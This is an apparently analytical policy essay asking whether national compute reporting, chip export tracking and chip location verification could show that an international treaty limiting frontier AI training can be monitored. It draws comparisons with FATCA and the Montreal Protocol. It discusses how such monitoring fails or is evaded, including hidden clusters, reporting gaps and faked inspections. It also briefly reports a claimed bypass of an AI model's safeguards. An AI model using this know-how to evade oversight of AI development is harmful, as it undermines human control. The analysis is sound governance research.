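The OECD copied FATCA before it had produced any data, since foreign banks did not send their first reports until 2015. Its spread is therefore not a clear case of a national system proving itself first. By 2014 the United States had shown that the system was politically feasible, because foreign banks and their governments had agreed to hand over customer records under threat of losing money in the world's largest financial market. Once banks had to build reporting systems for Washington, it was also cheaper for other tax authorities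 to ask for similar data.

The later record also did not show that FATCA worked well at home. In 2019 GAO found that the IRS had trouble matching bank reports to tax returns because foreign banks often omitted taxpayer numbers or gave inaccurate ones. Some IRS databases did not store data from paper filings, and the agency had stopped pursuing its comprehensive plan for using the information. A chip register could fail in the same way if companies reported every sale but gave buyers' names or serial numbers in formats that officials could not match.

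In May 2014 the United States, along with Switzerland, Singapore and Luxembourg, signed a declaration supporting automatic exchange, but it did not adopt the OECD standard. *Loophole USA* (2015), a critical account by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, summarises the American position as being that joining was unnecessary because FATCA was technically similar. However, FATCA differed in who had to give information to whom. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, describes it as originally a "strictly non-reciprocal measure". The United States later promised some partners more information in return, but The Tax Adviser (2016) reported that Congress had not acted on the legislation this would require.

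GAO concluded that adopting the standard would give the IRS no additional information on accounts held by Americans and could impose new costs on American banks. It also warned that the IRS would lose information on the foreign accounts of citizens who were tax residents of partner countries. *Should the United States Adopt CRS?*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, disputes this warning, arguing that American law could treat those citizens as American tax residents under the standard. Even if the essay is right, the United States was already getting most of what it wanted, and joining would mainly have added obligations.

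The same could happen with AI chips. If the United States used its influence over chip supply to make foreign buyers report where their chips were, other countries might well copy the reporting system. But the United States would then have less reason to accept a treaty that gave China the same information about American chips, because it would already be receiving reports on foreign ones.

### Spray cans and the Montreal Protocol

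Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. According to the economist Bohm, spray cans accounted for about 62% of American use of the two main CFCs that year. The United States began to phase out most CFC sprays in October 1978.

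Much of the change happened before the ban. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that spray cans released 511 million pounds of the gases in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a fall of 41%. After environmental groups called for boycotts, SC Johnson and other companies switched to different propellants and advertised the fact. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that almost every American company had switched before the ban. The American experience therefore showed that substitutes worked, but gave little evidence about whether a government could enforce a ban on unwilling companies. The substitutes were also so much cheaper that Mexico's spray industry switched on its own initiative, with government support.

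Bohm thought other countries might well follow because the ban seemed to have done little economic damage. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands did introduce bans. In 1983 the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland proposed a worldwide ban on nonessential CFC sprays. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay, they pointed out that the United States and others had already shown that the alternatives "were technically and economically feasible". Advocates might make a very similar argument for a national AI register.

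The European Community was not persuaded and preferred a cap on production capacity. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on CFCs. European spray makers continued to deny that alternatives existed, although Andersen and colleagues point out that the European sprays sold in the United States contained no CFCs. The companies almost certainly knew already that the substitutes worked.

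The Europeans had a commercial reason to resist CFC controls. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) cites an estimate that the American ban cost American CFC producers 20% of the world market, while European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that company executives often sat on European delegations. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he recalled that the Americans came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

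Science and business interests then changed the politics. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. The following year DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, backed international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected strict American rules and saw a chance to replace a barely profitable product. Substitutes for CFCs were likely to cost five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them, but customers would not pay that much while CFCs were available. Benedick gives more of the credit to scientists, and says most of them still regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly during the negotiations.

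In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join even if the American experience had not convinced them. That experience became more useful once governments had agreed to cut, because countries that still used CFC sprays could meet the early targets by banning them. The United States had already done this and had to make its cuts elsewhere.

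The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously. American industry supported it, and it also bound the European competitors who had gained from the earlier ban. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol and the OECD standard, where the obligations would have fallen more heavily on its own economy. Three agreements involving one country are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that how well a government's national system runs gives other states little evidence of whether it will join an agreement. The Kyoto Protocol and the OECD standard could operate without the United States, but a treaty to limit frontier AI would lose most of its value if either the United States or China stayed out.

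### CFC-11 and the atmosphere

Governments were supposed to end nearly all CFC production by 2010, and they reported close to zero production of one variety, CFC-11, from 2006. Scientists can check such reports without visiting a factory. CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for decades and spreads around the world, so instruments at remote stations can measure how much remains.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used such measurements to estimate emissions. They assumed that CFC-11 has an average lifetime of 57.5 years, so without new emissions its concentration would fall by about 1.7% a year. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by only 0.85% a year, so emissions were replacing about half the loss. Some emissions were expected, because old insulation foam still leaks CFC-11. But from mid-2015 to mid-2017 the concentration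 fell by only about 0.4% a year, so emissions were replacing roughly three-quarters of the loss.

| | 2002–2012 | 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | 54 ± 3 | 67 ± 3 |
| Production that governments reported | falling to near zero | near zero |

The gas might also have declined more slowly because air was circulating differently and less CFC-11 was reaching the upper atmosphere, where sunlight destroys it. Montzka and colleagues tested this with climate models and found that circulation could explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%, which no simulation with constant emissions reproduced. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 also began to rise and fall together with industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia.

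Leaks from old foam were an unlikely explanation, because the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably producing CFC-11 without reporting it. Other scientists later traced roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back.

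Atmospheric measurements detected an increase that national reporting had missed, even though the extra 13,000 tonnes a year were less than 4% of peak emissions in the late 1980s. Any country can sample the same air with its own instruments, which avoided the problem of 1959, when the Soviet delegation rejected American seismic data. Self-reporting still mattered, since the measurements were evidence of a probable violation only because governments had promised to stop production and reported that they had. The Hawaiian data pointed to a region, but not to a specific factory, and didn't show whether any government knew about it. The findings were published more than five years after the increase began.

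### What carries over to data centres

Metering is the part of these systems that applies best to AI. The largest training runs take place at a limited number of big industrial sites, as sulphur emissions from coal do, and a regulator can exempt small sites. However, a count of FLOP is only a proxy for danger, whereas a chimney monitor measures the pollutant itself. Power companies also operate their own monitors, and a rival state would not accept self-monitoring without some check for tampering.

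Record-keeping by intermediaries also carries over to AI. Like banks, cloud providers already know who their customers are, and they know how much computing power each one uses. After FATCA, some foreign banks closed Americans' accounts because reporting on them was expensive and risky, and cloud providers might similarly turn away customers whose work triggered reports. Cloud providers' records would be least useful for monitoring a government that trains models in its own data centres.

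The incentives to cheat are much less similar. A power company that falsified its emissions would save the price of some allowances, and a secret CFC producer could undercut its competitors. Neither kind of cheating would give a state an advantage in war, but a secret training run might. High compliance with pollution rules is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with an AI treaty.

Monitors of the ozone layer also had more time to find violations than monitors of AI training would have. In 2018 Technology Networks' *Emissions of an Ozone-Destroying Chemical Are Rising Again* reported Montzka's view that the damage should be minor if the new source were found and controlled soon, although emissions had by then been high for about five years. A large hidden cluster could finish a training run within weeks.

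The scientists who sampled the air in Hawaii found signs of production that governments had not reported, without knowing in advance where to look. A training run can't be detected this way, because it releases nothing that builds up in the atmosphere for other countries to measure. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but only if analysts look in the right place.

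## How national compute reporting and training rules have worked

Governments depend heavily on companies for information about training runs. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union, some American states and China have adopted rules that make AI developers report to officials or publish safety documents.

As of October 2026, no government appears to require a licence before a training run or to keep a full register of AI chips, so the measures that matter most to the treaty plans have no operating record. Most of the existing rules let a company proceed once it has notified officials or published its documents. China requires advance clearance to offer a service to the public, but not to train a model.

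| Rules | Who reports | What they report | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US draft rule, 2024 (never in force) | Anyone in the US with a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP or a very large cluster | Current and planned runs, clusters, security, test results | Commerce Department | $10,000 or a year in prison, under an older law |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | The model's existence, technical documents, serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
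| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, reports on new models, serious incidents | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, defined much as in California | Safety framework, serious incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
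| China's algorithm and generative AI rules | Public services that could influence public opinion | Security assessment and details of the algorithm | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service; fines of up to 100,000 yuan under the algorithm rules |

### The American reporting duty

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, came closest to creating a national compute register. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The department relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information about industries that matter to national defence.

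The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it published a draft rule that proposed quarterly reports instead (Federal Register, 2024). On four fixed dates a year, a company would email BIS about any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, or any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, that it had or planned to have within six months. BIS would then ask about the training, the results of red-team tests, and how the company protected its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company would have 30 days to answer. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have to confirm this for each of the next seven quarters.

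The American reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second corresponds to 100,000 H100s, at the speed the MIRI draft implies for that chip. A company with a cluster half that size would not have to report the cluster, although it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days. The company would still have to report the run, but if it did not, officials would have no record of the cluster where it took place. The MIRI draft would require monitoring for any cluster above 16 H100s, a threshold about 6,000 times lower than the American one. The American timetable also left a gap, because a company that decided on a 23-day run on 16 April would not have to report it until 15 July, when it could have been over for two months.

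The reporting duty also covered very little. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that all or virtually all models in use fell below the training threshold.

The draft, reproduced in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), contains no penalty of its own. BIS would have had to rely on the Defense Production Act, which allows a fine or prison for anyone who wilfully refuses to provide information. The Act also lets officials inspect a company's books and premises and take sworn testimony. But BIS proposed no routine inspections, and its checks would have been mainly follow-up questions.

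Other governments could see almost none of this. The Act prohibits officials from publishing what companies tell them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Chinese officials could read the questions in the draft rule, but they had no way to find out whether the answers were complete or even how many companies had answered. A government that wanted to reassure a rival with its register would have to decide at the start which results to release, and would have to tell companies before they reported.

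*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports that France's AI Commission thought the order's provisions "contribute to reinforcing American dominance by slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities". The commission was judging American motives and apparently did not treat the order as a test of whether anyone could monitor AI development. If an ally reads a domestic measure this way, a rival may well do the same.

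### Willingness and detection

Sceptics can fairly say that the survey tested whether companies were willing to answer, not whether officials could find those that were unwilling. BIS wrote to companies it had already identified. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, major developers and providers of computing power replied. The survey had no equivalent of the chimney meters in the American sulphur programme. To measure detection, BIS would have needed an independent count of large training runs and clusters to work out what share the reports had missed, but it never published one.

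A supporter can answer that such checks begin with self-reports. Once a company has reported a figure, officials can compare it with someone else's records, and a lie becomes an offence. The most useful records would probably come from cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, because they usually have no reason to lie for a customer. According to Bernabei and colleagues, the 2023 order was to make American providers verify their customers' identities, partly so that officials could see whether foreigners were training models in American data centres.

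Suppose a developer reports a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the American threshold, and its cloud provider's bill shows 50,000 H100s for 30 days. At full speed, these chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The developer's figure is right if they averaged 40% of full speed, but the run exceeded the threshold if they averaged 80%. Officials can therefore use the bill to set an upper limit and decide whether to ask questions, but they would need logs from the chips to determine how much computation the run used. If a company trains models in its own data centres, there is no outside provider whose bills officials could consult.

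Domestic companies would also resist closer checks. Bernabei and colleagues expect that governments might first verify chip use nationally, to check whether their own companies obey the law. The proof-of-concept argument depends on that order. But they doubt that companies would welcome official software on their chips, even if it recorded only a few facts, such as whether a run had passed a threshold. They cite the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help unlock a terrorism suspect's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could decide whether the government could compel a company to help. A national trial of chip verification could settle such legal questions within one country, and a treaty would need answers to them.

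### A duty that lasted less than 15 months

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (US Code note, reproduced by CustomsMobile). Three days later he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). Where those changes would take time, agencies were to grant all available exemptions at once. The quarterly reporting rule was still a draft and never took effect.

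The compulsory survey had gone out less than a year earlier. Such a quick reversal is discouraging for a rival considering a treaty meant to last decades. Chinese officials might have concluded that American companies can report their training runs, but that an American president can end the requirement with a signature. Trump ended the duty for reasons other than technical failure, however, so the episode is not evidence that reporting is infeasible. The Defense Production Act is also still in force, and a later president could use it to send out the same survey. A rival could better judge a rule's durability by whether it rests on a statute, whether both American parties support it, and whether companies have built the reporting into their ordinary work. The 2023 duty had no AI statute behind it, and companies had hardly begun to report.

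Treaties offer only limited protection here, since governments can leave them too. But a state usually has to give notice before it withdraws from a treaty, which gives the other parties time to prepare, whereas it can change its domestic rules without warning other countries.

### Notification in Europe

Under the European Union's AI Act, which binds 27 countries, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Its technical documents must state the compute used in training, the training time and an estimate of the energy consumed.

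The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times lower than the American one and would cover GPT-4, but it is ten times higher than the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. The two-week notification period is long for a large cluster, because 100,000 H100s at full speed could pass the threshold in 28 hours. Developers plan such runs months ahead and normally know that they will exceed the threshold, so an honest company should notify early. A company that claimed to have been surprised could finish training before notifying. The Act would not require either company to wait for permission.

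These duties took effect in August 2025, but developers whose models were already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a provider that refuses access. The Commission has had these powers for only two months, which is too short a time to show how often it would notice a false or missing notification.

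Unlike a purely national register, the European system relies on a common institution to do the checking for twenty-seven governments, and many of the companies it supervises train their models on another continent. Officials in Brussels can ask an American developer about a training run in Texas because the developer wants to sell in Europe. This is evidence that officials can collect information about training across borders. However, that leverage depends on wanting access to the European market, which a government does not need when it trains a model for its own intelligence service. The Act also does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it excludes the projects that would worry a rival government most.

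### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same model, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The developer can still make the model more capable by letting it use more compute to answer questions, because that doesn't count as training.

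Developers must publish a report when they release a new model, but they do not have to announce training runs. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally. This coverage of internal use is unusual, because most AI laws apply only once a model reaches the public.

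The law relies on publication and on employees, and nobody inspects the data centres. Anyone can compare a company's framework with what it later publishes about a model, and the law protects staff who report a serious danger. Insiders can notice things that no meter would record, which is why the MIRI draft also relies on whistleblowers. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised summaries of incidents. These will give outsiders some idea of what companies report, but without names, they will not let a foreign government check any of the reports.

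New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. It also creates an office that will assess large developers and publish annual reports. An office with a permanent staff could learn over several years which reports tend to be wrong, and that experience would be useful to an international inspectorate. The Act's main duties begin in January 2027, so it has no results yet.

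Repealing either state law requires a legislative vote, so both are harder to withdraw than an executive order. But an American state cannot sign a treaty or order the federal government to open its computing sites. A rival country could reasonably treat California's law as evidence about American companies and voters, but as very weak evidence about what the federal government would accept.

### China's filing rules

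China has collected reports on AI for longer than any of these governments. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) within ten working days of starting the service. They state the algorithm's type and use, and submit a self-assessment. The CAC publishes part of each filing, so foreigners can read company names and short descriptions of the algorithms.

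In August 2023 China extended the duty to generative AI and added a security assessment. In practice a company needs clearance before launching a public chatbot. A 2024 technical standard describes the tests. Staff check at least 4,000 samples of the training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

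This filing system is the nearest thing to a working licence for AI, and it shows that Chinese officials can process hundreds of applications without stopping the industry. It provides little evidence about monitoring compute. The rules contain no compute threshold, much of the testing concerns political content, and a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China does not need to file. A laboratory could therefore carry out the country's largest training run without having to file with the CAC before release.

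The CAC looks for services that have not filed. In June 2025 it said the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products that broke its rules, including some that offered generative AI without registration. This is more evidence of detection than the American survey produced. However, the figure comes from the CAC itself, and apps that advertise to the public are far easier to find than a data centre whose owner wants to hide it.

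Because China lacks independent regulators, its agencies may find it hard to punish a laboratory the leadership wants to succeed. An agency might at first overlook a slightly understated training run and later help conceal a forbidden one. Provincial officials may also protect companies that bring local growth and prestige, since they benefit from both. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their factories.

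China's pollution reporting improved after Beijing sent central inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities. Its civil nuclear regulators work alongside IAEA inspectors even though they are not independent. So a Chinese system can probably make companies and provinces obey when the central leadership wants them to. It can't restrain the leadership itself, so a treaty partner would need other evidence that the leadership was complying.

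The American record suggests that the difference between the two countries is smaller than the argument implies. BIS is part of a department whose head the president can dismiss at will, and it abandoned its reporting duty when the president changed his mind. American courts, legislatures and journalists can make such reversals public and sometimes block them. This helps a foreign government learn whether a rule is still in force, but it doesn't make the regulator independent.

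### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could make a company withdraw its newest models within hours. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including foreign employees working in the United States, could access its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models down for all customers that day.

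Officials had acted on a tip rather than on information from a reporting system. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave users the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic disputed this, saying that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique and that the technique had uncovered minor weaknesses that other public models could find.

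The legal basis was new and uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter invoked a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also invoked a power in the export regulations that applies when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and it had said in published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

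On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, the department lifted the controls on both models. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic had agreed to add new safeguards against such workarounds. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* adds that OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

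The order required a licence for exports, transfers and access, but it did not require Anthropic to stop a training run or limit the size of the next one. It could have affected development indirectly, since foreign researchers at the company lost access to the two models until the exemption of 26 June for Mythos 5. But Anthropic's American staff could have gone on training successor models throughout. The episode shows that a government can quickly stop the sale of a model, but not whether it could find and stop a training run that a company had not disclosed.

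Other states could verify the order unusually easily, because anybody abroad with an account could try the models and find that they no longer worked. The reasons for the order were much harder to check. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, and warned that without broader safety rules the department might have to rely on more such private letters. A foreign government cannot tell from a private letter which danger would trigger the next one, so it has no standard to copy or negotiate over.

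The letter may also have looked to Chinese officials much more like protection of an American lead than like the restraint of domestic industry that a treaty advocate would want them to see. It rested partly on rules meant to keep technology from Chinese military intelligence, and its purpose was to keep foreigners away from the models.

### Pauses that nobody outside could check

AI companies also paused some of their own training in 2026. A voluntary pause is closer to what a treaty would require than the order to Anthropic was, because it concerns development, and a company that really pauses loses time to its competitors. But a pause is much harder for outsiders to confirm. Customers notice when a company withdraws a model, but stopping a training run doesn't affect the models they already use.

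Electricity use would also be inconclusive, because a company that paused a training run might use the idle chips to serve customers or run other experiments, and the data centre would then draw about as much power as before. Its heat, as measured by satellite, would change little. A sharp fall in consumption would be some evidence of a pause at that site, though the run could have moved elsewhere. An outside auditor could learn more from the company's job records and the chips' logs, if the auditor could check that these were complete.

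The American rules would not have filled this gap even if they had survived. Under the 2024 draft, a company would have reported its plans every quarter, and an interruption of a few weeks could have begun and ended between two reports. California forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, so a company that falsely announced a safety pause might break the law there. To enforce the law, the Attorney General would first have to learn that the announcement was false, most likely from an employee.

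## How chip tracking has worked, and how China has answered it

American export controls on AI chips have the longest record of any AI measure against people who work hard to evade it, because smugglers can make millions of dollars by defeating them. By contrast, companies had little reason to hide from the reporting rules of the past three years.

An export control requires a seller to get a licence, but officials can enforce it only if they know where the goods go after the sale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. BIS, the bureau that drafted the 2024 reporting rule, traces chips through licensing and trade data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes these methods in an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre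 at Georgetown University. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. The designer's records may show only the first buyer, so BIS has to identify the later ones.

The bureau has a small budget for this and outdated technology. The administration asked Congress for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar (2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*) thinks the bureau would still be short of money.

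American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This may catch smugglers who don't expect it, but it is no use as a demonstration to a rival because it works best while nobody knows about it.

### Counting smuggled chips

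In October 2026 Tavenner cited an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The number probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a central estimate of 466,000. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that measures trends in AI.)

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI made two estimates, one based on exports and one on sales in China. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate channels, about 157,000. It reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

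The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators are assumed to notice. If they know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 400,000 at 25%, and a million at 10%. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

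| Epoch AI's estimate (90% range) | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The number of smuggled chips grew by two-thirds in 2025, but their combined computing power tripled because smugglers had switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. A register that counted chips without recording each chip's model would have missed most of the growth in computing power.

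Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), a report from an American think tank, put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Part of its evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where 132 listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later used the CNAS number to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents for both years, and Epoch AI modelled its count of dealers on the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three totals are probably wrong in the same direction.

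### The main cases

Two companies account for more than four-fifths of the chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. Prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Super Micro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. In the indictment, they specifically allege that servers worth $510 million reached China. Epoch AI estimates that the whole scheme involved about 80,000 chips.

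The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Outsiders can't tell whether the remaining chips, roughly 50,000, went to China or one of the counts is incomplete. The United States and Singapore are investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has "counted every one" of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Treaty inspectors would also compare import records with a count on site.

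Most other cases are far smaller. In November 2025 prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals with smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia. Another case, which ended in a plea deal, involved 1,776 chips.

These cases set a minimum for the total, but they are a poor guide to how much investigators missed. Searches of trade data can find very little of the smuggling. The investigative group C4ADS (2026) mapped several routes into China, including purchases by universities, and Tom's Hardware reports that the group identified $13.4 million of chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. That is about half a percent of the amount prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case alone. Inspections can fail too. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen cited reporting that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had shown inspectors other servers with copied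 serial numbers.

Investigators also tend to find smuggling late. Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Prosecutors can still punish a crime discovered two years later, but by then a treaty partner's rival would have been using forbidden chips for two years.

Half of Epoch AI's method would fail against a government that hid its own chips. That half relies on dealers in China, whom journalists can interview because selling smuggled chips there is not a crime. Dealers advertise because they need customers, but a ministry with a secret cluster would not. Only the export-end half would remain, and it would not cover chips made in the country's own factories.

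The smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but roughly a third of China's. Supporters of tracking can argue that 3% is a good result for a small agency dealing with a long foreign supply chain, since most officials would call a national register a success if it missed only 3% of chips. But an American treaty negotiator would care more about the chips' share of China's computing power.

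### Measuring distance with a signal

The record so far mainly shows how well paperwork, tips and visits work, because most of the smuggling took place before chip companies offered a technical way to check a chip's location after its sale. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning does not work well for this, because the signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative is to time how long a chip takes to reply to a message.

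1. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key on each chip and records which chip has which key.
2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.
5. Officials multiply half that time by the speed of the signal. The chip can't be further away than the result.

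Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, or about 200 km through optical fibre. A round trip of 10 milliseconds leaves five for each direction, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, or within about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre.

| Round trip | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
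| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

The chip is usually much closer than this, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Officials can therefore conclude from a quick reply that the chip is nearby, but they learn very little from a slow one. When the possible cheat is a state, they should also use the larger of the two distances, because a state could use a radio link, which carries signals through the air faster than fibre does.

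If a chip that is meant to be in Singapore responds to a server there within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a response from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds. The test is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip in Hanoi would have to respond to a server in the same city in under a millisecond to show that it is not in China.

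The method is cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by IAPS, a think tank that helped develop the idea, estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The difference may depend on how many existing servers the operators can use, and a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used Google's cloud. Even the highest annual figure is half a percent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment.

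A chip that is switched off, disconnected or in a warehouse does not respond, so the method reveals little about chips in transit, as Avellar notes. Officials can learn something from a missing response only if they have a list of the chips that should respond, so IAPS suggests combining the method with a central chip registry.

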